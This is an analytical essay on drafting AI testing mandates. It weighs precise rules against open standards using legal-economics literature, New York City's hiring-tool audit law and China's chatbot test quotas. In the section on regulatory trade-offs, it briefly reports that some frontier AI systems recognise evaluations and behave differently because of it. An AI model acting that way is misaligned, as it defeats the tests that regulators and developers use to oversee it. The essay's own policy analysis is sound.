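# Should laws on AI evaluation use precise rules or open standards?

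## What a law on AI evaluation has to specify

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what people could misuse it for. Developers run evaluations to track progress, advertise their products and look for dangers before release. Legislators have begun to require some evaluations. A testing mandate is a legal duty to evaluate an AI system or to have someone else evaluate it. Whoever drafts one has to decide how much of the test to specify in advance.

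In the United States, the states acted first. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Massachusetts may go further by requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. Its Senate passed this provision in July 2026, but the bill was still held up in negotiations with the House in December, according to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026). In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would have a new regulator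 in the Commerce Department set up an evaluation regime for advanced AI.

### What counts as an evaluation

The term "evaluation" has no settled definition. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science by an international group of experts, counts benchmarks, red-teaming and audits as evaluations. The draft guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* covers only automated benchmarks. A law that requires "evaluation" without defining it could mean any of the following.

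A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, so that anyone can compare models' results. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives results on 350 questions in which a model has to work out what went wrong in a virology experiment. Every model in the comparison scored above the human average of 40%.

In red-teaming, people or other AI models probe a system for inputs that make it misbehave, without a fixed list of questions. One such exercise, at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, had more than 2,200 participants and, according to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), found numerous weaknesses in the models tested. A red-team exercise produces a list of faults, and a short list may mean either that the model is safe or that the team didn't think of the right inputs to try.

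A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could help someone do serious harm. It can be a benchmark, a red-team exercise, or what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls an uplift study. In an uplift study on biology, one group of people might plan a laboratory procedure with the model's help while another has only the internet. The difference between the groups' results is the model's contribution.

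An audit is a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with the standards, policies or procedures that apply to it. The auditor need not run the model. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists tasks for outside reviewers, including checking whether a developer's biological-weapons test measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology.

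### The choices in a testing mandate

Any law that requires AI testing must either specify or leave open seven things: which systems it covers, which risks the test addresses, how the test is run, what counts as a pass, when the test takes place, who conducts it, and what follows from the result.

The law first has to specify what it covers, so that developers know whether the duty applies to them. Laws usually do this with a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetical operations used to train the model. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites thresholds of 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked. It adds that compute is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are only a proxy for risk. Drafters also have to choose between the model, which is the trained program alone, and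 the system, which adds such things as a chat interface, content filters and tools. This choice affects the result of an evaluation, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that outcomes may depend substantially on how the tester configures the system.

A law can define the risks to be tested as broadly as "catastrophic risk" or as narrowly as help with one class of weapon. That choice determines which experts the tester needs and whether any developed test exists.

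Most of the detail is in the test protocol, the full instructions for one evaluation. It covers the tasks, tools, number of attempts and scoring, and usually a pass mark. Small differences in the protocol matter. The Frontier Model Forum reports that when outsiders repeat a developer's test, the model is sometimes surprisingly sensitive to minor changes in the wording of the prompt. A larger problem is elicitation, which means drawing out abilities that a model has but does not show at first, for instance by giving it tools or training it further. A tester who makes little effort at elicitation will get a reassuring result from a capable model.

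The number of attempts limits what a test can prove. Suppose a model produces a certain harmful output once in every 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 300 of them produce no harmful output is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a test with that result is good evidence that the true rate is lower than one in 100. If the rate is instead one in 100,000, the chance of the same result is 99.7%, and the tester learns almost nothing from it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the boundary between these two situations. It falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of attempts, so ruling out a harm ten times rarer takes roughly ten times as many attempts. The eight existing test suites that Kaur checked against this boundary were large enough for frequent kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic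 ones.

A pass mark needs a point of comparison, and human performance is an obvious candidate. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* shows how much the result then depends on the choice of test. Every model scored above the human average on the virology questions. On a second test, about faulty laboratory instructions, every model scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates. A law that failed any model scoring above the human comparison group would have failed every model on the first test and none on the second.

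The federal bills differ on when models are tested, who tests them and what follows from the results. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including use within the company. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. MONITOR would require a licence for each release, whereas FRONTIER contains no binding federal safety standards, but all three bills would let the government block a dangerous model. A test result could also have milder consequences than a block. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes screening models with a cheap benchmark and holding a costly expert red-team exercise only for those whose score suggests a high potential for misuse. Under developers' own safety frameworks, crossing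 a capability threshold triggers safeguards and then a second assessment of whether they work.

### Three meanings of "standard"

Lawyers, engineers and regulators use the word "standard" for different things. To a lawyer, a standard is a command whose content someone decides when applying it, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", whereas a limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule. To an engineer, a standard is a document. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) uses NIST's definition, an "agreed-upon way to carry out a technical process", which experts develop and a recognised professional body typically approves. In regulation, the word often means a level of performance, such as an emission standard that a car has to meet.

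One lawsuit could involve all of them. A judge who applies a standard of adequacy might look for guidance in a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, and find in it a standard of 40%. An adjective or a different noun removes the confusion: open standard for the legal command, technical standard for the document, pass mark for the level. (Engineers also speak of an "open standard" when a document is free for anyone to use. That usage has no bearing on the legal one.)

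Abdu and Jacobs argue that in AI policy, companies and officials talk about benchmarks as though they were technical standards, which gives benchmarks an authority that comes from consensus among experts in the relevant field. Many benchmarks never went through such a process, and the companies that sell AI have a major role in designing them. The industry's own account partly supports this. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged that there was a lack of technical standards for testing frontier capabilities, which makes results hard to compare. In January 2026 NIST wrote that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge".

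### One duty in three drafts

Precision is a matter of degree. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades national policies' treatment of red-teaming on a five-step scale, from no mention, through encouragement without a definition, to specific methods and scenarios. Schuett and colleagues also treat what they call rules and principles as ends of a spectrum, and they think the right point on it can differ between requirements. A single requirement can also be precise in some respects and open in others. One of their examples of a rule, a duty to evaluate a frontier system for dangerous capabilities before release, is precise about timing but open about nearly everything else. Similarly, the EU's AI Act sets a numerical threshold for coverage but does not itself contain a test protocol.

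Schuett and colleagues sketch an evaluation duty at three levels of precision. The drafts below show how that duty might read for biological weapons. The protocol in the last draft is invented.

- Draft (a): The developer of a frontier model shall test it adequately for serious risks.
- Draft (b): Before releasing a frontier model, its developer shall test by state-of-the-art methods whether the model helps people to make biological weapons, and shall report the result to the regulator.
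- Draft (c): Before releasing a frontier model, its developer shall run Virology Protocol 1 with ten attempts at each task. A model passes if it succeeds in no more than 40% of attempts.

| Choice | Draft (a) | Draft (b) | Draft (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | "Frontier model", undefined | "Frontier model", undefined | "Frontier model", undefined |
| Risk | Any serious one | Biological weapons | Whatever the protocol measures |
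| Test protocol | Open | State of the art | Fixed |
| Pass mark | Open | None | 40% |
| Timing | Open | Before release | Before release |
| Tester | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Consequence | Open | A report | Open |

Under draft (a), the developer first guesses what "adequately" requires, and a regulator or court makes the final decision, possibly after something has gone wrong. Nearly everyone would agree that biological weapons are a serious risk, but people could well disagree on whether a benchmark is enough, whether outsiders have to take part, and whether a model that has changed since its last test needs a new one.

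Draft (b) specifies the risk and mostly settles the timing, though it is unclear whether "release" includes use inside the company. It also leaves unclear what counts as help. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how leading organisations use the word "uplift". RAND, a research institute, applies it to any gain in human performance from access to AI, and the UK's AI Safety Institute applies it to assistance for people with harmful aims. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human subjects. Developers who follow different definitions could all claim to use the state of the art and still send the regulator figures that aren't comparable. Draft (b) also sets no pass mark, so a developer could find that a model gives substantial help with a weapon, report this, release the model the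 next day and still comply.

Draft (c) has a pass mark but no provision for a model that fails. The developer might have to abandon the release, or might be free to adjust the model and rerun the test until it passes. The draft also doesn't specify whether the tester switches off the model's safeguards first, which could change the score a lot. Even naming a test can be ambiguous, because one name can cover different versions. The laboratory-instructions test on which OpenAI's models fell short of the scientists came from a benchmark called ProtocolQA. OpenAI rewrote 108 of its multiple-choice questions so that the model had to answer in its own words, which made them harder. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, describes ProtocolQA as 82 questions and keeps the multiple-choice format. A statute that required only "ProtocolQA" would allow both versions.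 Above all, draft (c) depends on the protocol being a good measure of the danger. If answering virology questions turns out to be a poor guide to making a weapon, a developer can comply fully with the law and still have a dangerous model.

When a statute leaves a gap, a regulator can fill it with administrative rules, or a standards body can fill it with a technical standard that the law then cites. A statute like draft (a) can therefore be supplemented by provisions like those in draft (c), which different people write and which may be easier or harder to change than the statute.

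A legislature that mandates testing has to decide how much to fix in advance, how much to leave for later, and who should settle the rest. A fixed test gives developers certainty and is easier to enforce, but it can go out of date and encourage box-ticking. An open duty can follow the science, but it leaves developers uncertain and makes more work for whoever has to judge them. Schuett and colleagues recommended in 2024 that regulation of frontier AI start mostly with principles and become more rule-based over time. They based this on stated assumptions, including that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and they accept that a reader who rejects the assumptions may prefer more rules from the start. The disagreement is sharper because the people who know most about testing these models often work for the companies being tested, and because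 the field that would have to supply the tests is young. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the field immature and notes that some frontier systems can recognise an evaluation and behave differently because of it.

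## When it pays to fix the content of a law in advance

Before writing a precise rule, a lawmaker has to study the subject, choose a test and get enough people to agree on it. An open standard is quicker to write, but it leaves much of that work to every firm that has to follow it and every official or judge who has to apply it. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, built an economic theory of legal drafting on this difference. Which form is better depends in large part on how often people will have to follow or apply the law.

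### Costs paid once and costs paid repeatedly

Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, holds that rules and standards differ only in when a law gets its content. In Kaplow's water pollution example, a rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply. A standard might forbid the release of hazardous substances and leave a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous.

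The list costs more to write, because someone has to investigate every candidate substance, including some that no factory will ever release. But it is cheaper to follow, because a factory owner can look up a substance, whereas under the standard the owner may have to pay experts to predict what a court would decide. The list is also cheaper to apply, since the court only has to establish what the factory released. A law is written once but followed and applied many times, so the case for making it a rule gets stronger the more often people use it.

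Posner's *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* sets out the simplest version of the theory, in which nobody takes legal advice under either a rule or a standard. The legislature compares the one-time cost of writing a rule with the cost of judging a case under a standard, multiplied by the expected number of cases. If a rule cost $1 million to write and saved $50,000 per case (both figures are invented), it would pay for itself after 20 cases.

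A rule also tends to shape what firms do, because they are more likely to find out what the law requires when that is easy. A firm facing an open standard may guess, and take too little care or too much. A rule can therefore be worth writing even if few cases ever reach a court.

Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, points out that an open standard, such as a duty to do what others in the same business do, may cost less to follow than a complex rule. An AI developer could perhaps find out how its main competitors test their models, and match them, more easily than it could master a long protocol. But the law would then require no more than those competitors already do.

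A vaguely worded statute can work much like a precise rule if people can predict how it will be applied. Kaplow argues that the word "hazardous" works almost like a list if everyone expects courts to rely on a recent government study of dangerous chemicals. Similarly, a regulator could bring a duty of adequate testing close to a precise rule by publishing the protocol it intends to use when judging developers.

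### Timing and detail

Rules can be as subtle as standards. Kaplow separates when a law's content is decided from how finely it distinguishes one kind of conduct from another. A rule could name one benchmark for all models, or it could set out forty protocols for different models and risks. An official applying a standard, such as a duty of adequate testing, has the same choice, and could ask only whether the developer hired an outside tester or spend months examining how hard that tester tried to draw out the model's abilities.

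In practice, the rules in tax codes and many safety regulations draw finer distinctions than a jury would if asked what tax or safety measures were appropriate. Standards seem more subtle than rules only if one imagines a judge with unlimited time. Anyone who compares a simple rule with a painstakingly applied standard will attribute to when the law's content was fixed a difference that comes from its level of detail.

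A more detailed rule can solve some objections to testing mandates, such as the objection that a single benchmark is too crude because it treats a chemistry model like a general chatbot. But if nobody yet knows how to measure the danger, more detail won't help, and the lawmaker has a reason to settle the law's content later.

A more detailed law is more expensive to write, learn and enforce, but it can also improve behaviour among the people who learn it. Kaplow gives the example of a complicated scheme of permitted routes for hazardous cargo. Most drivers can ignore it, while those who regularly carry such cargo will take the trouble to learn it. High spending on compliance therefore doesn't prove that a law is too detailed. A long protocol for frontier models might be expensive for each developer but still worth having, because only a few developers would need to read it.

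### How rules miss their target

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, Diver (1983) names three qualities a lawmaker wants from a rule. A rule is transparent if its words have clear meanings that its audience agrees on. It is accessible if people can apply it to a real situation without too much difficulty, and congruent if it produces the behaviour the lawmaker wanted.

Diver uses a retirement rule for airline pilots to show how these qualities conflict. Suppose the aim is to ground pilots when the expected cost of their accidents exceeds the cost of replacing them. A rule that grounds everyone at 60 is perfectly transparent, but it is over-inclusive because it grounds some pilots who could still fly safely, and under-inclusive because it lets some dangerous younger pilots keep flying. A rule against flying with "an unreasonable risk of an accident" seems to match the aim,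 but two examiners could easily disagree about the same pilot. A set of tables that combines age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and many other factors might be both objective and accurate, but it would be hard to use.

Exceptions don't remove the conflict. An exemption for "reasonably healthy" pilots over 60 brings back the vagueness, while one for those who can lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying. Pilots who don't qualify will also ask for waivers, and handling these requests uses up some of the money the simple rule was supposed to save.

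A pass mark on a virology benchmark could be over-inclusive, blocking a model that knows a lot of microbiology but gives no practical help with a weapon. It could also be under-inclusive, allowing a model that answers questions badly but is good at finding faults in a laboratory procedure.

Open standards produce mistakes too. In Diver's terms, greater transparency may replace errors of misapplication with errors of misspecification. An official who misjudges one developer may judge the next correctly, whereas a badly chosen test gives the same wrong result for every similar model until someone amends the law. Such repeated errors are worse when a single one could be catastrophic, but they are also easier to detect and fix.

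The best trade-off depends on the field. Diver expects transparent rules where offences are easy to hide, cases are numerous, or a large and scattered staff has to enforce the law, as in taxation and workplace safety. The law should be more flexible or more intricate where misclassification has serious consequences. Vague language is also politically attractive because a word like "reasonable" reduces how much legislators have to agree on, and agreement gets harder to reach as a legislature grows and its members' values diverge.

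Diver also argues that the criteria for granting a licence tend to be vaguer than prohibitions because licensing officials have to predict future conduct and weigh complicated effects, usually in a small number of important cases. Driving licences are an exception, because they are numerous and each matters little to society. Approving a frontier model for release looks more like the typical licensing decision, while checking hundreds of similar hiring tools looks more like testing drivers. Diver warns, however, that generalisations about the right degree of precision are "inherently suspect".

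### What firms know and regulators don't

Research before drafting can't uncover every relevant fact, because some are known only to the firms. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, model a regulator who knows what a precaution is worth to society but not what it costs each firm. Their main example is the capital that banks must hold to absorb losses.

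In the model, the cost of the precaution is either low or high, and the benefit lies in between, so the regulator would like only low-cost firms to take it. But the law has to treat all firms alike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benefit is $10 million per firm and the cost is either $4 million or $14 million. If p is the probability that a firm's cost is low, the expected cost is 4p + 14(1 − p) million dollars. This is less than the benefit when p is above 40%, so a regulator who has to write a rule in advance should require the precaution only then.

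Under an open standard, the regulator announces a general duty, watches what firms do and then decides what was enough. The firms' early choices reveal something about their costs, which can lead to a better requirement. But firms have to guess how much the regulator will require. Those that do too much waste money, and those that do too little have to catch up later, usually at a higher cost. Kotowski and colleagues find that open standards do relatively well when the regulator is very uncertain about costs and catching up is cheap.

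They also find that firm size matters. A single large firm can influence the final requirement, so it has a reason to disguise its costs, whereas a small firm among many does not. In the example above, suppose that a large firm with low costs takes no precaution at first, and that adding it later would cost $11 million instead of $4 million. The precaution would then cost more than its $10 million benefit, so a regulator who weighs costs against benefits will not require it. The firm can foresee this and delay on purpose, which a rule announced at the start would have prevented.

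By Kaplow's reasoning, the small number of frontier AI developers weakens the case for a precise rule, because few firms share the benefit of drafting it. But these developers are large relative to their market, and their early practice could heavily influence what a regulator later accepts as adequate testing. A regulator that waits may also be unable to catch up once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained program), because the developer can't recall the copies.

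The model fits AI evaluation imperfectly because it assumes perfect enforcement and a regulator who already knows the precaution's benefit. For dangerous-capability tests, that benefit may be more uncertain than the cost.

### How long a rule has to last

Kaplow's comparison depends on how often people use a law, which in a fast-moving field depends on how long the law's content stays correct. Korobkin gives the example of a safety device that gets cheaper as technology improves. A rule that excuses manufacturers from fitting the device might be right one year and wrong the next, but a standard that requires every precaution worth its cost would still be right.

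Adding a lifetime to the comparison gives a simple break-even condition. A precise rule is cheaper than an open standard only if

F < L × n × s

A precise rule pays off if L is greater than F / (n × s), where L is the number of years its content stays useful, F is the extra cost of drafting it, n is the number of regulated firms, and s is the yearly saving per firm. The saving covers the firm's cost of working out what the law requires and the regulator's cost of judging the result. It doesn't include the cost of running the test, which the firm may have to pay under a rule or a standard.

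Suppose that F is $8 million and s is $0.5 million (all numbers here and in the table are invented). With six frontier developers, the rule saves $3 million a year and has to last about 2.7 years to pay for itself. With 400 vendors of hiring tools, it saves $200 million a year and pays for itself in about 15 days. The last column shows what happens if the regulator can update an existing protocol for $2 million.

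| Regulated firms | Saving per year | Break-even life of an $8 million rule | Break-even life of a $2 million update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $3 million | 2.7 years | 8 months |
| 16 | $8 million | 1 year | 3 months |
| 400 | $200 million | 15 days | 4 days |

For frontier models, then, the case for fixing a test in advance depends heavily on whether the test stays informative for a few months or a few years, and on how much it costs to revise. Both factors matter much less in the calculation for hiring tools, but that calculation assumes that one protocol suits all 400 products. If tools that rank written applications need a different test from tools that score video interviews, F rises and fewer firms share the cost of each protocol.

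The most important omission from the sum is the harm done by a wrong test. Let h be the extra harm society should expect each year from errors under the rule, compared with the open standard. The condition becomes F < L × (n × s − h). Suppose that a bad test creates a 1% chance each year of releasing a model that causes $1 billion of damage, and that evaluators free to choose their methods would have caught the problem. Then h is $10 million a year. That exceeds the $3 million a year saved with six developers, so the rule would not be worth its cost however long it lasted. With 400 vendors, the same h would barely matter, but h might be larger, because a test that misses discrimination could miss it in hundreds of products at once.

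If developers would do less testing under an open duty than a fixed protocol requires, the harm h is negative, and the case for the rule is stronger than the drafting costs suggest. An outdated rule stays in force after L runs out, so until someone replaces it, developers have to keep paying for a test that gives the regulator little information.

The calculation so far also leaves out the option to write the rule later. Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2004), in *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking*, treat a new law as an investment that the legislature can't fully recover if circumstances change. Suppose there is an even chance that research over the next year will show the proposed test to be useless. Waiting a year avoids wasting the $8 million half the time, an expected gain of $4 million. It also gives up one year's saving, which is $3 million with six developers and $200 million with 400 vendors.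 On these numbers, and leaving out h, the legislature should wait if there are six developers and write the rule now if there are 400 vendors. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, makes this kind of argument against hasty AI bills. But delaying a precise rule doesn't have to mean having no law, since an open standard could apply in the meantime.

Posner doubts that legislatures can do such calculations. To choose between a rule and a standard, they would have to estimate drafting costs, enforcement costs, the price of legal advice and the likelihood of accidents. If hearings and studies supplied this information, they would also show what the rule should require, and there would be no reason to leave the question to the courts. If the legislature holds less thorough hearings, it first has to decide how thorough they should be, which raises the same problem. Posner writes that in practice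 legislatures mostly copy earlier laws.

This objection is strongest when the choice between a rule and a standard is close. If drafting the rule for hiring tools cost $80 million instead of $8 million, the rule would still pay for itself in about five months. The same tenfold error for frontier models would raise the break-even life from 2.7 years to 27, and nobody can confidently predict how long a test for these models will stay useful.

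### Whether precise rules give certainty

The saving depends on firms and officials being able to tell more easily what a precise rule requires. Evidence from nursing homes suggests that this may not hold when there are many rules. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) compared inspections in Australia and the United States. From 1987 Australia used 31 broad standards, one of which called for a homelike environment. The United States had more than 500 federal rules by 1986, and most inspectors also had to check state rules, which brought the total to over a thousand. The researchers had expected the Australian standards to produce inconsistent ratings.

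They tested this in a sample of 50 homes in two Australian states. While a government team of two or three inspected a home, an experienced nurse rated it separately, without discussing the standards with the team. Both rated each standard as met, requiring action or requiring urgent action. The reliability coefficient for total scores was 0.93, where 1 means perfect agreement, and rose to 0.96 after the team and nurse compared notes. Even on the standard for a homelike environment, they gave the same rating in 88% of homes.

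American studies had found much less agreement. In one, state and federal inspectors visited the same 20 homes about a month apart and cited 437 deficiencies in total, of which only 8% were cited by both. In Tennessee, two teams inspected 21 homes with a day between visits, and the second cited only 25% of the regulations that the first had cited. Agreement was higher in a study in New York and Massachusetts, where both teams were in the home at the same time and 58% of deficiencies were cited by both.

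These figures overstate the contrast because they measure different things. Suppose two teams each cite 20 out of 500 regulations and have five citations in common. Only a quarter of each team's citations match, but the teams disagree on just 30 regulations (15 cited only by the first team and 15 only by the second) and agree on the other 470, or 94%. Easy passes don't fully explain the Australian result, since fewer than half of the ratings were "met" on 12 of the 31 standards. Still, the article gives no like-for-like figure for official inspections in the two countries.

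A comparison within the United States supports the same conclusion. In Wisconsin, pairs of professionals rated nine homes on just 11 criteria, with a reliability of 0.78. Their ratings had no statistically significant relationship to the number of deficiencies that government inspectors had cited in the same homes.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite also observed 103 inspections, which offer an explanation. American inspectors couldn't check everything, so they relied on a few familiar rules. They tended to find problems in their own field, such as nursing or pharmacy. Teams typically noticed a problem, searched for a regulation to cite, and marked the remaining rules as met without discussing them. The same problem could lead to several citations or none, so additional rules gave inspectors more discretion. Australian teams could go through all 31 standards, list the evidence for and against each,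 and explain their ratings to the home's managers. The managers knew the standards too, as 93% of directors of nursing had taken a course on them.

Over-inclusive rules added to the inconsistency. In Chicago, an inspector found a man and a woman living in adjoining rooms that shared a toilet, an arrangement the regulations prohibited. Neither resident could use the toilet, and moving would have upset them. The inspector allowed the arrangement but warned the managers that another inspector might not.

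The researchers acknowledge that their samples were small and all their designs had flaws, and they suspected that inspectors in different Australian states applied the standards differently. Agreement between inspectors also doesn't show that a rating is correct. American inspectors systematically checked how staff gave out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, a problem that the initial Australian visits consistently missed.

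There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the result to AI. The American inspectors struggled with hundreds of rules, whereas a law that names one test protocol and one pass mark would not overload anyone. The comparison is more relevant to a law that keeps adding protocols as new models and risks appear. Software can also rerun an automated benchmark under nearly identical conditions, but inspectors can't repeat a nursing home visit that way. Finally, the Australian inspectors shared professional training and could ask residents about their lives. AI evaluation has no settled profession, and evaluators of catastrophic risk are trying to judge something that hasn't happened. If two evaluators make equally little effort to draw out a model's abilities, they may agree that the model is safe and both be wrong.

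## Writing the test or the threshold into the law

Lawmakers have already specified parts of AI evaluation in advance. New York City prescribes a calculation for hiring software, China sets quotas of test questions for chatbots, and the EU and several American states use training compute thresholds to decide which models their laws cover. There is far more evidence about the results of New York's rule than about China's.

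### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began to enforce it in July 2023. The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scores or ranks job applications. An employer that uses one has to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), New York was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

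The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. Langley (2026), in *NYC Local Law 144*, gives the formula:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the group with the highest rate

If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the selection rates are 0.30 and 0.50, and the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. For a tool that gives scores, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

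Software can do the calculation. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a program their audit firm built to do it, though they list data reliability among the problems they met. The city's rules also leave a good deal to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an auditor may leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, as long as the report discloses this. The auditor also decides how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore apply the formula correctly to the same tool and publish different ratios.

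The median is a questionable choice too. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, but men have 16 of the top 20 scores. The official impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, the interview rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, a ratio of 0.25.

### The missing pass mark

Local Law 144 has no pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws still apply.

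The city could have borrowed a pass mark from the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Adverse impact, also called disparate impact, means that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, even if it looks neutral. The tool in the first example falls short with a ratio of 0.60, and would have to select 40 women to reach 0.80.

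Wright and colleagues call the four-fifths rule a rule of thumb because a low ratio only creates a presumption that calls for further investigation. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on very few people. The ratio alone can mislead because it doesn't account for sample size. A tool that selects 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men also has a ratio of 0.60, but a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about half the time if the tool treated both groups alike. With 100 people in each group and the same selection rates, it would appear about once in 200 times. A tool that selects 4,100 of 10,000 women and 5,000 of 10,000 men passes with a ratio of 0.82, even though such a gap is very unlikely to arise by chance.

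The threat of federal enforcement behind the rule has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritise enforcing disparate-impact law. The order could not repeal the liability, which Congress wrote into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and rejected applicants can still sue.

### How employers stayed outside the law

About five months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators working with Wright and colleagues searched for audits and notices from 391 employers as job seekers would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8.

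The 95% of employers for which the students found no report did not necessarily break the law. Some may have had no such tool, or may have posted the report where the students didn't find it. Others may have used a tool and decided that the law didn't cover it. The researchers call this "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing report is lawful.

The high ratios also do not show that hiring tools in New York are mostly fair. An employer with a bad result has a reason to keep it private, because publishing it could help someone bring a discrimination case. The researchers put the maximum fine for a violation at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination case can cost much more.

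The definition of a covered tool made it easy to stay outside the law. The statute applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then defined those words more precisely. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors.

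The second of these tests can require an audit of one tool and exempt another that has more influence. If an employer gives the software's score a weight of 34% and two other criteria 33% each, the law covers the tool. If the employer gives the score 50% and a manager's opinion 50%, the score doesn't outweigh the other criterion, so the law doesn't cover the tool unless its score overrules the manager's opinion. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties because of internal arrangements that applicants can't see. Wright and colleagues found no formal way for an outsider to challenge an employer's decision that a tool is out of scope.

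In this case the precise wording was easier to avoid than the vague wording it interpreted. A court could easily have ruled that a score with half the weight "substantially assists" a decision.

### What the city's enforcers found

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The city's consumer agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, which misrouted 75% of them. In one case, the person who answered advised the caller to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY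 State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, add that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, their data and methods, and public posting. Some of these matters call for judgement, but a regulator can easily check whether a company has posted a summary. The agency had a formal workbook for investigations and could consult the city's technology office, but according to the Comptroller it used neither in these reviews.

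The choice of companies was a bigger weakness. All 32 came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so the review could not have caught an employer that had published none. In the students' sample, 373 of the 391 employers had published none.

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations proactively or to study why it received so few complaints. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the agency no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller, however, found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the agency rarely uses it.

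Kaplow's argument that rules cost less to apply assumes that someone applies them. New York City made the arithmetic easy, but it still had the hard task of finding out which employers should be doing it. The agency is partly at fault, and better enforcement might have produced many more audits. But even a determined inspector would have had to find out how each employer weighed its criteria.

### China's quotas for chatbots

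China has set pass marks for generative AI in technical standards. Its 2023 measures require a security assessment for services that are open to the public and could influence opinion or mobilise people, but they don't set out the test. The pass marks are in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (TC260-003), which the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. A national standard with the same basic design, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The "T" means it is formally only a recommendation, but a provider that needs the regulator's approval has good reason to follow it.

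TC260-003 sets these minimum quotas for testing a model's answers:

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The content questions must cover 31 risks, including violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, infringement of other people's rights and inaccurate answers. There must be at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 on each of the others. The standard also requires people to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable.

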